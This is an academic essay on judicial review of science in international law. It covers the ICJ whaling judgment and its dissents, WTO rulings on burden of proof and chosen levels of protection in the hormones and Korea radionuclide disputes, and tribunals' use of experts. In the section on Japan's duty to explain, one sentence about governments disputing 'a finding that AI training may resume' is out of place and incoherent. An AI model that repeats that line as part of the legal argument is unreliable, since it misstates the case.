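The International Court of Justice held, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits did not fall within Article VIII. It found by the same margin that Japan had violated the moratorium on commercial whaling in every year in which it issued them. In the seasons when the fleet took fin whales, Japan had also violated a ban on factory ships and a ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. The Court ordered Japan to revoke any existing permits for JARPA II and issue no more. It rejected one of Australia's claims, by 13 votes to 3, finding that Japan had properly submitted its research plan to the Scientific Committee for review.

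The moratorium concerns killing "for commercial purposes", but the Court interpreted it as covering all whaling except research under Article VIII and subsistence whaling by indigenous peoples. Japan's permits fell outside Article VIII, so Japan had violated the moratorium whatever its motives. The Court therefore saw no reason to decide whether JARPA II was commercial, and it did not say that Japan had lied about the program's purpose.

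Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) argue in *The ICJ Whaling Case* that the Court's approach reflects its reluctance to find bad faith, a finding that would have had serious diplomatic consequences. This reluctance was also sensible because the flaws in JARPA II could have come from either pretence or poor planning, and proving which would have required evidence of what officials were thinking. Under the Court's test, the permits were unlawful in either case.

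However, some passages in the judgment come close to accusing Japan of bad faith. The Court said that weaknesses in Japan's explanation supported the view that it had not chosen the sample sizes and launch date for strictly scientific reasons. It also cited the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who had told members of parliament in 2012 that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which was "prized" as sashimi. Judge Yusuf (2014), one of the four dissenters, thought the Court's conclusions amounted to a finding of bad faith that it had not openly expressed.

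### What the Court took from WTO law

When Japan changed its position on the standard of review, it quoted the Appellate Body's test in *Continued Suspension*, which requires coherent reasoning and respectable evidence. The Court recorded the quotation and set out its own test in the next paragraph, without saying where that test came from. Gogarty and Lawrence conclude that the Court took its test from WTO case law, and criticise the Court for not saying so or explaining why a test for food-safety measures suits a whaling treaty.

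The two tests have much in common. Under both, judges examine the state's own reasoning rather than asking whether they would have reached the same conclusion. A WTO panel checks whether the evidence supports the assessors' conclusions and whether those conclusions support the measure. The Court checked whether Japan's calculations supported its sample sizes and whether the sample sizes served its objectives.

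Unlike the WTO test, the Court's test has no clear step for checking that the science is reputable. The Court could have checked this when deciding whether a programme "involves scientific research", but it required little more than relevant objectives, systematic data collection and scientific staff.

This omission matters because the two tests measure reasonableness against different things. A government that bans figs because they damage children's kidneys has made a factual claim, and evidence on doses can show that the claim is unsupported. A government that wants to know whether minke whales are maturing later has only stated an aim, which may be trivial but cannot be false. If a court accepts that aim without question and asks only whether the programme fits it, the government has set the standard for judging its own programme.

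### Objections from the judges

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voted against the main finding. Yusuf called "reasonableness" an extraneous standard and said the Court should have reviewed Japan's conduct under Article VIII, the Schedule's paragraph on submitting permits, and the Commission's guidelines. Owada also disagreed with the Court's method of interpreting and applying the convention (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, 2014).

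Article VIII does not contain the word "reasonable", and it lets a government set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". If the drafters left the number to the government, a court that rejects 850 whales as too many seems to take back a power the treaty gave it.

The best reply relies on the words "for purposes of", which require a connection between the killing and the research. The number of whales is evidence of that connection. If someone orders 850 bottles of wine and says he is buying them to taste, the quantity is a reason to ask whether he has another purpose. A court can use the numbers in this way to decide whether the killing serves research, and still allow a government wide discretion over numbers within a genuine research programme. Yusuf's alternative does not remove the difficulty, because a judge who applies only Article VIII still needs a way to tell which purpose a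 programme serves.

Both dissenters also objected that the Court had judged scientific questions. Yusuf wrote that its function was not to conduct a scientific review of JARPA II's design and implementation, and Owada warned that a court must not exceed its competence in this way. The majority had said that it did not mean to second-guess scientists' judgments. That is mostly convincing for the sample sizes, because the figure of 131 whales came from Japan's researchers and experts on both sides agreed that the plan was unclear. The majority is more open to the objection on the programme's scientific output, because it called that output limited without citing an outside standard.

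Bennouna called the majority's approach "impressionistic" and said it rested on "queries, doubts and suspicions". The Court did repeatedly say that some fact "casts doubt" on the programme, and it never identified a single flaw that would have made the permits unlawful on its own. But the Court had asked Japan to explain its decision, so any doubt Japan left unanswered counted against it. Whether that was fair depends on who had the burden of proof.

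Some judges in the majority wanted a clearer test. Sebutinde (2014), in *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde*, agreed with the main result but thought the Court should have specified the criteria that guided it and defined the limits of a government's discretion more precisely. The Court partly met this concern by listing the seven factors before applying them. But a government that does well on four and badly on three cannot tell from the list whether its programme is lawful.

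A court could have ruled on most of the flaws in JARPA II's design before the first ship sailed, because they were visible in the 2005 research plan. They included conflicting research periods, samples that were too small and a missing analysis of alternatives. That year, sixty-three participants in the Scientific Committee refused to join its review of the plan and instead submitted criticism of its objectives and methods. The later catches and publications strengthened the case, but mainly confirmed what the plan already suggested. Gogarty and Lawrence therefore overstate the problem when they add that many whales will be dead before anyone can apply the test, because a programme must first run for years and produce data.

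### Whether a worthless programme would pass

The most serious academic objection is that the test is circular. Gogarty and Lawrence argue that the Court left "scientific research" undefined and then judged the programme by its own aims, which lets a state set the scope of its own obligations. They imagine a government that issues permits to study how eating whale meat affects public health. The study requires killing whales for their meat, so if its methods fit that aim, the programme appears lawful.

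A trial in which 200 volunteers eat 100 grams of whale meat a day for a year needs 7.3 tonnes, which two minke whales would supply if each yields about four tonnes of edible meat. A catch on the scale of JARPA II's target would feed more than 90,000 volunteers, and a government proposing such a trial would have to explain why it needed so many. It would also have to show that it had considered other sources, such as meat already in cold storage.

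A small, consistent but worthless programme would therefore probably pass the test, provided no other source of meat would do. The Court said it need not judge the merit or importance of a programme's objectives, and two whales would be a reasonable number for this one. The researchers could easily publish their results, so the programme would also satisfy the output factor. But the damage would be small, because the test ties the number of whales killed to the needs of the study. The treaty is concerned with whale stocks, so allowing a few pointless deaths is a much smaller failure than allowing a commercial hunt presented as research.

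A large programme with carefully drafted aims is a greater danger. The government could say that it wants to detect a very small effect on a rare disease, and a statistician might honestly calculate that this requires 90,000 volunteers. Japan lost partly because its plan did not explain why it needed to detect small changes quickly. A better-advised government could include the need for such precision in its objectives and then defend every later choice as a consequence of them. Within two years of the judgment, Japan had begun a new Antarctic programme with a quota of about 4,000 whales over 12 years.

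When interpreting Article VIII, the Court said that research programmes "should foster scientific knowledge". In such a case, a later court could use that phrase to reject a study of a question scientists have already answered, or a study that no competent scientist would consider worth doing. This would set a minimum standard, much like the WTO's requirement of respectable science, without requiring judges to rank research projects by importance.

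Gogarty and Lawrence would go further. They want independent experts to evaluate how much a programme contributes to knowledge, and the Court to weigh that contribution against the programme's commercial side. This would exclude the whale-meat study, but it could also exclude honest research with disappointing results. The result would also depend on what the chosen experts consider important, so a government might lose because its scientists ask unfashionable questions. A minimum standard of legitimacy avoids most of this risk and would still exclude plainly worthless programmes, but a large programme with respectable aims and well-explained numbers would remain difficult to challenge.

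## Who must prove what, and who decides how much risk is acceptable

Judge Bennouna objected that the majority in the whaling case had turned doubts into a finding against Japan. Whether a doubt should count against a state depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle a point. Many disputes about science also depend on how much risk a state has to accept, which evidence cannot settle. A tribunal can decide a case on either ground without deciding which scientists are right.

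### The burden of proof at the WTO

Suppose a state bans imported crayons because its laboratory measured lead in them. The exporting state replies that the instrument was faulty. The laboratory has since scrapped the instrument and lost the records. One technician remembers calibrating it on the day of the test, another remembers that nobody did, and the panel finds them equally believable. Neither state can prove its claim, so the ban stands if the exporting state has to prove that the measurement was unreliable, and falls if the importing state has to prove that it was reliable.

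Evidence is rarely exactly balanced, but science cases often have gaps in the evidence, which have the same effect. If nobody has studied a point, the party that had to prove it loses on that point.

At the WTO, the complainant must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument that the panel would have to rule in its favour if the defending state had no effective answer. The defending state must then answer it. The Appellate Body set out this rule in a 1997 textile case, *US–Shirts and Blouses*.

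The panel in *EC–Hormones* stated the rule but then held that the SPS Agreement puts the burden on the state that restricts trade. Many of the agreement's provisions begin with "Members shall ensure that", which the panel took to mean that members must prove their own compliance. It also relied on Article 5.8, under which a government can ask another to explain a measure that is not based on international standards. Finally, the agreement presumes that measures that conform to those standards are lawful, so the panel inferred that a government must justify any measure that does not.

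The WTO Appellate Body called this ruling "bereft of basis" in the agreement and reversed it. It reasoned that a duty to ensure something does not determine who must prove a breach. Governments would mostly use Article 5.8 to request an explanation before a dispute begins, and the explanation may help them build a case. The Appellate Body called the panel's last inference a non sequitur, because although the presumption may encourage governments to follow international standards, it does not justify penalising those that choose not to.

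The panel had also described Article 3.3, which allows states more protection than an international standard gives, as an exception that the defending state must justify. The Appellate Body held that Article 3.3 gives states an independent right, and that calling a provision an exception does not by itself shift the burden of proof to the defending state.

This ruling meant that, under Article 5.1, the United States and Canada only had to show that the EC had not based its ban on a risk assessment. That is much easier than proving that the hormones were safe, because a complainant can point out what its opponent's studies lack.

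The result on MGA, the hormone for which the United States and Canada withheld their confidential studies, is less harsh than it appears. The EC lost because it had no assessment of MGA, and studies that had led two governments to approve the hormone were unlikely to support a ban. The case would be harder if the withheld data showed a danger. The complainant might then win by keeping the data secret, unless the panel treated that refusal as evidence against the complainant.

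### Japan's duty to explain

In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) looked to Japan to explain why its whaling counted as research. A party that asserts a fact at the ICJ normally has to prove it, so Australia might have had to prove that the whaling did not serve research. In paragraph 68, which does not mention the burden of proof, the Court reasoned that a government that issues a permit has already determined that the killing is for research.

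The effect is clearest in the Court's treatment of non-lethal methods, where Australia did not have to prove that Japan could have met its objectives with a smaller catch and more non-lethal sampling. The Court gave three reasons why Japan's research plan should have analysed whether such methods could replace some of the killing. The Whaling Commission's resolutions and guidelines called for this, and Japan accepted that it had to give them due regard. Japan also claimed to kill no more whales than it considered necessary, which implied that it had considered the alternatives. Finally, Australia's experts had described 20 years of progress in non-lethal techniques. The Court found no evidence of such an analysis and noted that Japan had not explained its absence.

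The Court's conclusion follows the same pattern. It held that the evidence did "not establish" that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its objectives. If Australia had borne the burden of proof, the Court would have had to find that the evidence established they were unreasonable before ruling against Japan. Read literally, the conclusion means that Japan would have lost if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

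Judge Abraham (2014, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*) objected to what he saw as an underlying presumption against Japan. He found no manifest mismatch between the programme's aims and methods, and did not think the sample size manifestly excessive. Requiring a flaw to be manifest gives Japan the benefit of doubts that the majority expected it to resolve.

James Harrison reports on the Völkerrechtsblog that Owada also challenged the reversal of the burden of proof, invoking the presumption that states act in good faith. Under that presumption, a state that accuses another of pretence has to prove it. This is a strong argument against treating a gap in a research plan as proof that officials lied, but it is weaker against the majority's test, which did not depend on whether officials were honest. Abraham would probably have rejected this reply to Owada, because he thought the words "for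 purposes of" required the Court to examine Japan's aims.

The court might have ruled against the programme even if it had deferred more to Japan. Judge Xue gave governments more discretion than the majority did, within the limits of the convention's other rules and a duty of good faith. She accepted that JARPA II was for scientific research, but still found a breach because permits on that scale might harm the moratorium.

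Harrison thought the Court could be criticised for not explaining why it had reversed the burden. In another post on the Völkerrechtsblog, Nelson Coelho called the Court's reasons "too obscure" for such an important procedural decision.

The Court could have given better reasons. Japan had approved the research plan and could ask the scientists who wrote it why they wanted 850 whales, while Australia could only infer the answer from the documents. This argument would also arise if governments disputed a finding that AI training may resume. The Court might have added that Japan was relying on an exemption from a ban, but the Appellate Body's ruling on Article 3.3 suggests this is not enough on its own.

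The WTO's rule would probably have led to the same result. Australia had called two experts and presented a detailed critique of the research plan, which should have been enough to make a prima facie case. Japan would then have had to answer with the same thin documents.

### The right to choose a level of protection

A burden of proof cannot settle how much risk is too much. Suppose two governments accept an assessment that a food colouring will kill one in every million people who eat it regularly. One allows the colouring because the risk is so small, while the other bans it because it considers brighter sweets unnecessary. They disagree about policy, and neither has made a scientific mistake.

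The SPS Agreement lets each state decide how much risk is acceptable, which it calls the appropriate level of protection. In *EC–Hormones*, the WTO Appellate Body called this an "important right" (paragraph 172) but said that it was not absolute (paragraph 173).

The EC argued that Article 3.3 offers two separate routes to stricter protection, and that the one it had used, "scientific justification", did not require a risk assessment. The Appellate Body called the article "not a model of clarity" but rejected the argument. The article's last sentence subjects all stricter measures to the rest of the agreement, and a footnote defines scientific justification in terms that resemble a risk assessment. The Appellate Body admitted that this left little difference between the two routes.

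It described the duty to assess risk as a counterweight to the right to choose a level of protection. A government may decide to accept no added cancer from beef, but it still needs evidence that hormone residues could cause some. Without that requirement, it could defend any ban by saying that it accepts no risk.

The defending state's chosen level of protection then becomes the standard for judging its measure, because Article 5.6 forbids a measure that restricts trade more than that level requires. To establish a breach, the complainant has to prove that an alternative is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and restricts trade significantly less.

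### Korea's limits on food from Japan

This arrangement helped South Korea in *Korea–Radionuclides*. After the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, Korea restricted Japanese food in stages, according to the WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019). In 2011 it required additional tests on foods other than fish and livestock products. In 2012 it banned Alaska pollock from one Japanese prefecture and Pacific cod from five. In 2013 it extended the additional tests to fish and livestock products, and banned all fishery products from eight prefectures.

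Japan proposed that Korea instead test only for caesium, the radioactive substance the accident had released in the greatest amounts, and admit any food with no more than 100 becquerels of it per kilogram. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Korea already used this limit. Japan argued that food within the limit would also contain acceptably little strontium and plutonium, so Korean consumers would receive a radiation dose of less than 1 millisievert a year from food. Korea had adopted the figure of 1 millisievert a year from the Codex food standards.

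Korea said its level of protection meant keeping radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment, without a major nuclear accident, and "as low as reasonably achievable", as well as keeping consumers' radiation dose below 1 millisievert a year.

In 2018 the panel accepted this description, but said that Japan only had to show that its alternative would keep the dose below 1 millisievert. It found that Japan had shown this from 2013 on, even for people who ate only Japanese food. Before the accident, Japanese products made up 0.37% of the Korean food market. If a wholly Japanese diet gives less than 1 millisievert, a diet with that average share of Japanese food gets less than 0.004 millisieverts from it.

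The panel ruled that Korea was restricting trade more than necessary by keeping the measures in place, but it accepted that the 2011 tests and 2012 bans had been justified when Korea introduced them. In 2011 there was too little data to support the alternative, and in 2012 Japan itself had considered the pollock and cod unsafe to sell.

The WTO Appellate Body reversed the ruling against Korea under Article 5.6 because the panel had accepted a level of protection with three elements but tested the alternative measure against only one of them, the dose limit. That limit was the most Korea would tolerate, and a dose below it was not necessarily as low as Korea could reasonably achieve.

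The Appellate Body did not decide whether Korea's level of protection could be reduced to a number. The panel had to compare Japan's alternative with every element of the description it had accepted, because it had not found that the dose limit already covered the other elements or that those elements were too vague to apply. It might have made the first finding because the international bodies behind the limit had considered both background radiation and what was reasonably achievable. It might have made the second because it had heard that "as low as reasonably achievable" describes a process and not a particular dose, and had noted a lack of evidence that Korea had followed this principle before the dispute.

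The Appellate Body also expressed no view on the panel's findings about contamination and diet. Japan therefore lost without any finding that its fish was dangerous. Brewster and Fischer describe Korea's victory as "based on procedure". 平 (2019) explains in *韓国ー日本産水産物等の輸入規制上級委員会報告* that the Appellate Body overturned the findings that Korea had discriminated against Japanese food and could not rely on Article 5.7. It did not replace them with its own rulings, so the restrictions continued.

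The ruling gives governments a reason to describe their level of protection broadly, because a complainant may have to satisfy every part of the description. The Appellate Body's rules limit this tactic. The description must be precise enough for a panel to apply Article 5.6, and it carries more weight if the government gave it before adopting the measure. A panel may also infer the real level of protection from the measures the government applies.

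The panel could have relied more on this last point. Korea applied limits on radioactive substances to food in general, and the panel had found that Japanese food within the caesium limit would also meet Korea's limits for strontium and plutonium. If Korea accepted those amounts in other food, it is hard to see why the same amounts in Japanese food would pose more risk than it was willing to accept. By explaining this, the panel might have been able to rule for Japan without reducing Korea's level of protection to a single number.

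### Whether fact and choice can be separated

These rulings depend on distinguishing a factual finding about risk from a choice about how much risk to bear. For example, a panel can review evidence on how much caesium cod contains, but the state decides what level is acceptable.

The 1 millisievert limit shows why this distinction is hard to maintain. The most widely accepted model of radiation and cancer assumes that no dose is certain to be harmless, so it gives no safe limit. The experts who developed the international guidelines followed the principle that contaminated food should not add significantly to the radiation people receive anyway. Deciding what is significant is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, even when scientists make it and express it as a number. The model's assumption about very small doses is also partly a choice to be cautious, because the effects of such doses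 are hard to observe.

Assessors in other fields make similar choices. When Australian officials averaged a range of possible values for the risk from imported apples, they were also choosing how to handle their own uncertainty. A different rule would have produced a different risk estimate from the same evidence.

The hormones panel tried to separate scientific risk assessment from political risk management. In paragraph 181 of its report, the WTO Appellate Body rejected this distinction because it had no basis in the treaty's wording. It did not claim that facts and values are inseparable.

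The Appellate Body's ruling moved the line between risk assessment and risk management more than it removed it. The panel had treated careless farming as a matter of risk management, but how often farmers misplace hormone implants is a factual question, even if no laboratory experiment can answer it. Whether to tolerate the resulting risk is still a management choice.

One way to separate scientific questions from questions of acceptable risk is to ask whether complete data would settle the disagreement. It would settle a dispute about the amount of strontium in cod, but not one about whether 0.004 millisieverts a year is worth avoiding. Assumptions such as the radiation model are harder to classify, because better data might settle them eventually, but probably not before a tribunal has to rule. A tribunal could require assessors to state such an assumption openly, let the government adopt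 it as part of its chosen level of caution, and check that the assessors applied it consistently.

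## How tribunals obtain and weigh expert evidence

Members of a tribunal have to learn some science before they can check a claim about strontium in cod or sample sizes for whales. They can appoint experts, hear the parties' experts, sit with scientific assessors, or rely on reports from a standing scientific body. The choice can affect the result, because judges who cannot evaluate data themselves depend on the people who explain it to them.

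### Four ways to learn the science

Suppose two states share a lake. One says that the other's tannery is killing the mussels, and the other blames warm summers.

If the tribunal appoints experts, it asks both states to suggest names and raise objections, chooses perhaps three biologists and sends them written questions. The states comment on the answers and then question the biologists at a hearing. The biologists work for neither state, but the judges may be tempted to adopt whatever they say.

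If the states call their own experts, each submits a written statement from a scientist. At the hearing, the other state's lawyer cross-examines that scientist, looking for assumptions she cannot defend, and the judges also ask questions. This exposes weak arguments well, but it helps less when both scientists are competent and defend their views, because the judges then have two opposed opinions and no obvious way to choose.

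An assessor sits with the judges and advises them, but does not vote. English judges have long heard ship-collision cases with experienced mariners as assessors. The ICJ's Statute allows assessors, though the Court has never used them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also lets tribunals choose scientific experts to sit with them. An assessor can explain a point as soon as a judge is confused by it. But if the assessor advises the judges in private, the states in the dispute cannot correct the assessor's mistakes.

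The lake may also have a commission whose scientists reported on the mussels years earlier. They did not write the report for the lawsuit, and many specialists probably agreed on its text. However, the report may not answer the question in dispute, and the parties cannot cross-examine it. Relying on such reports also fails when a commission's scientists cannot agree, as often happened in the Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee.

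### The WTO's power to consult experts

WTO panels mainly appoint their own experts. The SPS Agreement has a provision on experts, and Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding also lets a panel seek information from any person or body it considers appropriate. The panel may set up an expert review group, which writes a joint report, or consult scientists individually. It may also reject the advice it receives or decide not to ask for any.

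The Appellate Body limited this power in *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, the dispute over testing each variety of fruit. The panel's experts had suggested that Japan could instead measure how much fumigant each variety absorbs. The panel ruled for the United States on that basis, although the United States had not argued for this alternative. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because a panel may use experts to understand a complainant's case, but not to make that case for the complainant.

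In *EC–Hormones*, the EC objected that the panel had consulted five scientists individually instead of forming a group. The WTO Appellate Body held that panels could do either. All the parties had agreed to the selection procedure, and the five included nationals of each party.

The panel in the second hormones case, *Continued Suspension*, also refused the EC's request for an expert group. It wanted to hear minority views, which a group might leave out when negotiating a joint report. This was a good reason, because a government may rely on minority science, and a panel therefore needs to know whether a respectable minority exists. The EC later called the decision "disastrous" because the experts had given the panel irreconcilable answers.

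### The EC's complaint about its scientists

The EC's larger complaint in *EC–Hormones* was that the panel had preferred its own experts to the EC's scientists, and had ignored even those experts when they helped the EC. The panel, however, presented its experts as confirming a conclusion it had already reached, that no study of growth promotion showed an identifiable risk if farmers followed good practice. The US Trade Representative's brief in the later case, *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2008), quotes the passage.

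On appeal, the EC said that the panel had made no attempt to discuss the views of the EC's scientists. The WTO Appellate Body found that the panel had summarized their articles and opinions but set them aside because they dealt with hormones in general, not with residues in meat. The EC's other evidence failed for the same lack of specificity, so the panel had a reason for discounting these scientists that did not depend on who employed them.

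The EC had a better case about how the panel treated some of its own experts' evidence. One of them, Dr André, had called the synthetic hormone MGA a "real risk", but the panel did not mention this. The panel also reported that its experts had made clear that hormone abuse would be about as likely with a ban as without one. The EC pointed out that these experts had said they were speculating or had attached strong reservations. The Appellate Body did not consider this inaccuracy egregious, and it held that a panel has wide discretion over which expert statements to mention.

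Appeals over how a panel handled expert testimony rarely succeed, so the selection of experts matters more. A party that objects only after seeing how a panel uses an expert's answers will usually be too late. In *Continued Suspension* the EC objected to particular experts before they had answered any questions, and this time it won.

### Boisseau and Boobis

To find experts for *Continued Suspension*, the panel first asked Codex, JECFA and IARC for names. When the parties disagreed about the candidates, the panel asked the parties for names too. This produced 71 suggestions. Forty of these scientists were available, and 35 sent details of their careers and possible conflicts of interest. Every candidate but one drew an objection from at least one party. Only six of the available scientists had extensive experience in risk analysis, and each drew an objection.

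In March 2006 the panel chose six experts. It excluded people with close links to drug companies, to campaigning or to the authorities that made policy on the hormones. It allowed people who had worked on JECFA's assessments, because it thought they could help the panel understand those assessments.

Two of the six experts were Dr Jacques Boisseau, a former director of the French agency for veterinary medicines, and Dr Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. Boisseau was a member of JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and took part in its evaluations of all six hormones. Boobis was a member from 1997 to 2006 and took part in four of the evaluations. When JECFA re-evaluated the three natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired the session and Boobis was one of two joint rapporteurs. The EC's ban rested on an assessment that rejected JECFA's conclusions, so the EC argued that the panel was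 asking the two men to judge criticism of their own work.

The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel must not appoint an expert if there is an objective basis to conclude that the expert's independence or impartiality is likely to be affected, or to have justifiable doubts about either. It rejected several of the EC's objections under this test. Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were not dangerous, but he was speaking about medical treatment. Boobis had received money from drug companies, but the EC had not shown that those companies had links with makers of veterinary drugs or of these hormones. The Appellate Body also said it expected experts to hold views, even very strong ones, about their own field.

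It accepted the objection about JECFA, mainly because the panel had asked the two men to do more than explain JECFA's reports. The panel asked them whether the EC's assessment showed that treated meat could harm people, and relied on their answers. Boisseau used JECFA's acceptable daily intakes as the benchmark. He said the EC could establish harm only with data showing that those limits were not conservative enough, or that people who ate treated meat would exceed them. When the United States asked whether the evidence on the other five hormones was sufficient for a risk assessment, Boobis replied that JECFA had thought so when it made one.

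These answers did not show that either scientist was dishonest. The Appellate Body thought that anyone in their position would naturally compare the two assessments and favour or defend JECFA's. But the panel needed to know whether the EC's evidence could support the EC's conclusions.

Canada replied that JECFA works by consensus, so its reports do not belong to any one member. The Appellate Body answered that members who join a consensus tend to identify with it, and that these two experts had held leading positions. The panel had argued that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own. The EC answered that journals do not send a paper for review to the scientists whose theories it contests. This may overstate journals' practice, since editors sometimes consult the criticised author. But an editor can discount such a review or ask for others, while the panel depended heavily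 on these two experts.

The Appellate Body found that the panel had violated the EC's right to due process and failed to make an objective assessment of the matter. The two experts had answered most of the panel's questions, and the Appellate Body doubted that anyone could separate their testimony from the rest of the analysis. It said this alone could invalidate the panel's findings on the ban, but it also found the other errors. According to the WTO (2008), the EC told other members the report was one of the Appellate Body's most important so far.

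The two men's ties to JECFA mattered because the EC had attacked JECFA's work, so the ruling could encourage governments to attack the leading scientific body in a field in order to exclude its members as experts. The requirement of an objective basis offers some protection. The EC's scientific committee had disagreed with JECFA in detail and in writing years before the panel looked for experts, and a panel could be more suspicious of criticism that first appeared during the litigation. *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2017) describes institutional affiliation as something that may cast doubt on an expert's impartiality, which leaves room for such distinctions.

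### Experts as counsel in Pulp Mills

The ICJ has traditionally relied on the parties to supply scientific evidence. Article 50 of its Statute allows it to commission an expert opinion or an inquiry, and it did so in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, in which naval officers advised it on whether anyone could have laid mines off Albania without being seen from the coast. It rarely used the power in the decades that followed.

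The weakness of this practice became clear in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, which the Court decided in 2010. Argentina complained that Uruguay had allowed a large pulp mill on the river that forms their border, and that the mill was polluting the water. Each side filed thousands of pages of technical material, and some of the scientists and engineers who had worked on it addressed the Court as members of the legal teams. Because a lawyer cannot cross-examine opposing counsel, the other side could answer these experts' factual claims only in its own speeches to the Court.

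The Court said that people who give evidence based on their scientific knowledge should appear as experts or witnesses, so that the other party and the judges can question them. It then weighed the studies itself. For example, Argentina blamed the mill for a bloom of algae in February 2009, but the Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused it. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult Argentina, but not its duties to protect the river.

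Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in a joint dissent that the Court could not adequately assess such complex evidence on its own, and that it should have appointed experts or arranged for cross-examination of the parties' experts. They considered the WTO's practice of consulting outside scientists a better model. They also criticised the habit of consulting experts without telling the parties. They thought this might be excusable for a minor technical point, but that in a scientific dispute the parties must be able to see the advice and comment on it.

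Their criticism of experts who appear as counsel is hard to answer, and the majority largely shared it. Their preference for experts appointed by the Court is more debatable, because appointment can also cause problems. Only two years earlier, the WTO had reversed the hormones panel, partly because of the panel's choice of experts. But the parties in that case knew who the experts were and what they had said, so they could object, which a state cannot do if it does not know that the judges have consulted anyone.

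### The witnesses in the whaling case

Three years later, the parties in *Whaling in the Antarctic* presented their scientists as experts. Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist from California, and Nick Gales of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian who had long advised his government on marine mammals. All three gave written statements, then answered questions from both sides' lawyers and from the judges.

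Appointing either Gales or Walløe as an expert would have been risky for a WTO panel, because their impartiality could be questioned. Gales worked for one of the parties, and Walløe came from Norway, which allows commercial whaling. These ties mattered less at the ICJ hearing, where everyone knew which side had called each expert and the other side could cross-examine him.

Walløe's testimony was useful mostly where it weakened Japan's case. Australia's experts agreed with his concessions about the poorly explained sample sizes, the arbitrary six-year period and the plan for fin whales, and Japan could hardly dismiss its own witness as biased. The judges could therefore rely on those concessions without deciding which side's scientist was better.

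The Court gave less weight to his support for Japan's minke target because it wanted to know why the researchers had chosen that number, which an outside scientist's approval could not explain.

The Court used Walløe's testimony to support its judgment but did not need it, because the main contradictions were visible in Japan's own plan. Without his concessions, Japan could have argued more plausibly that the judges had misunderstood the statistics. A better-prepared witness might have explained Japan's choices, although the Court would probably have asked why the plan did not explain them.

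Cross-examination thus worked well partly because Walløe was candid, and judges cannot count on every expert to be. If an expert confidently defends all the weak points in his evidence, a lawyer may fail to expose them, and judges with no adviser of their own may not notice them.

### The ICJ's practice since then

The Court has kept using party experts in this way. In 2015 it heard several in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about damage around the San Juan River. In 2022 it heard experts on the water flows of the Silala in a case between Chile and Bolivia. By then the two sides' experts agreed on much of the science.

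The ICJ has also become more willing to appoint experts. In 2016 it sent two to the Caribbean coast, where Costa Rica and Nicaragua disagreed about the physical geography of a beach they both claimed. The experts reported that a water channel that had mattered to the boundary no longer existed, and the Court relied on that finding in 2018. The question was well suited to appointed experts because they could answer it by inspecting the site.

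In 2020 the ICJ appointed four experts to help it calculate what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for wartime damage. The Court still judged their evidence for itself. In its 2022 judgment it used one expert's work on looted minerals but did not adopt another's very high estimate of deaths.

In November 2024, the ICJ's judges met IPCC scientists before the hearings on the Court's climate opinion. The Court announced the meeting, which addresses part of the complaint about secret advisers, but states had no chance to question the scientists in open court. That did little harm because states broadly accepted the IPCC's findings, but it would be a poor precedent for a case in which they did not.

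### Independence in a small field

The hormones panel said that excluding JECFA's scientists would deprive it of internationally recognised specialists, and Canada warned that excluding them would shrink an already small pool. The WTO Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but held that it could not override the parties' right to a fair process.

In a very small field, this rule might leave nobody to appoint. For example, only 12 people might study a rare potato disease. If five of them wrote the international assessment that the importing state rejects, three advise that state, and two work for exporters, a panel that excludes all ten has only two candidates. Those two may have been left out of the earlier work because they know less about the disease.

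The panel can reduce this problem by dividing the questions. It can ask the people who wrote the international assessment what they did and why, and ask outsiders whether the importing state's evidence supports its conclusions. The outsiders need not study potatoes, since a statistician or a specialist in another plant disease can often tell whether a conclusion follows from the data. The hormones panel had already put questions to JECFA as an institution. It reasonably thought individual members would speak more freely than JECFA's officials, but it could have questioned those members without asking them to evaluate the EC's assessment.

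### Secret data and public hearings

Experts may also know things that they cannot share. Dr Ritter, who advised the first hormones panel, said that the only information he had about MGA was proprietary, so he had not used it. The panel's record therefore lacked relevant data that one of its experts had seen.

A tribunal could let its experts read such data under a promise of secrecy and report their conclusions. That would protect the company, but the losing state could not check whether the experts had interpreted the data correctly. Letting a few scientists from each side read the data under the same promise would be fairer, provided the company trusted them to keep that promise.

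Secrecy also affects whether outsiders can judge the hearing. *The Formation Process of WTO (Soft) Norms* (Pauwelyn, 2009) recounts that *Continued Suspension* was the first WTO case in which the panel and the Appellate Body opened their hearings to the public. WTO rules make appeal proceedings confidential, but the Appellate Body reasoned that the parties could waive confidentiality for themselves. It showed the hearing on closed-circuit television in another room and cut the connection whenever Brazil or China, which wanted their statements kept private, spoke. Pauwelyn observes that this made the two countries look as if they had something to hide.

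Public testimony lets other scientists notice errors that the judges may be unable to spot. It may also make experts more reluctant to disagree with their colleagues or employer. To protect trade secrets, a tribunal can close part of a hearing and publish a summary, as long as the parties still see the evidence against them.

### The power to choose

Even an independent expert brings opinions to the case. Suppose 70% of a large field thinks a pesticide is harmless and 30% thinks it is dangerous. If a panel picks three scientists at random, there is about a 34% chance that all three will call it harmless, compared with about 12% if it picks six. A panel that consults only a few experts could easily conclude that no respectable scientist supports a ban, even though almost a third of the field does.

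Deliberate selection can reduce this risk or make it worse. A panel that looks only for eminent people will tend to find those who wrote the prevailing assessments. A panel that lets each side choose an equal number of experts may give a tiny minority the same weight as everyone else. Candidate lists matter too, since the bodies that suggest names have often already taken a position.

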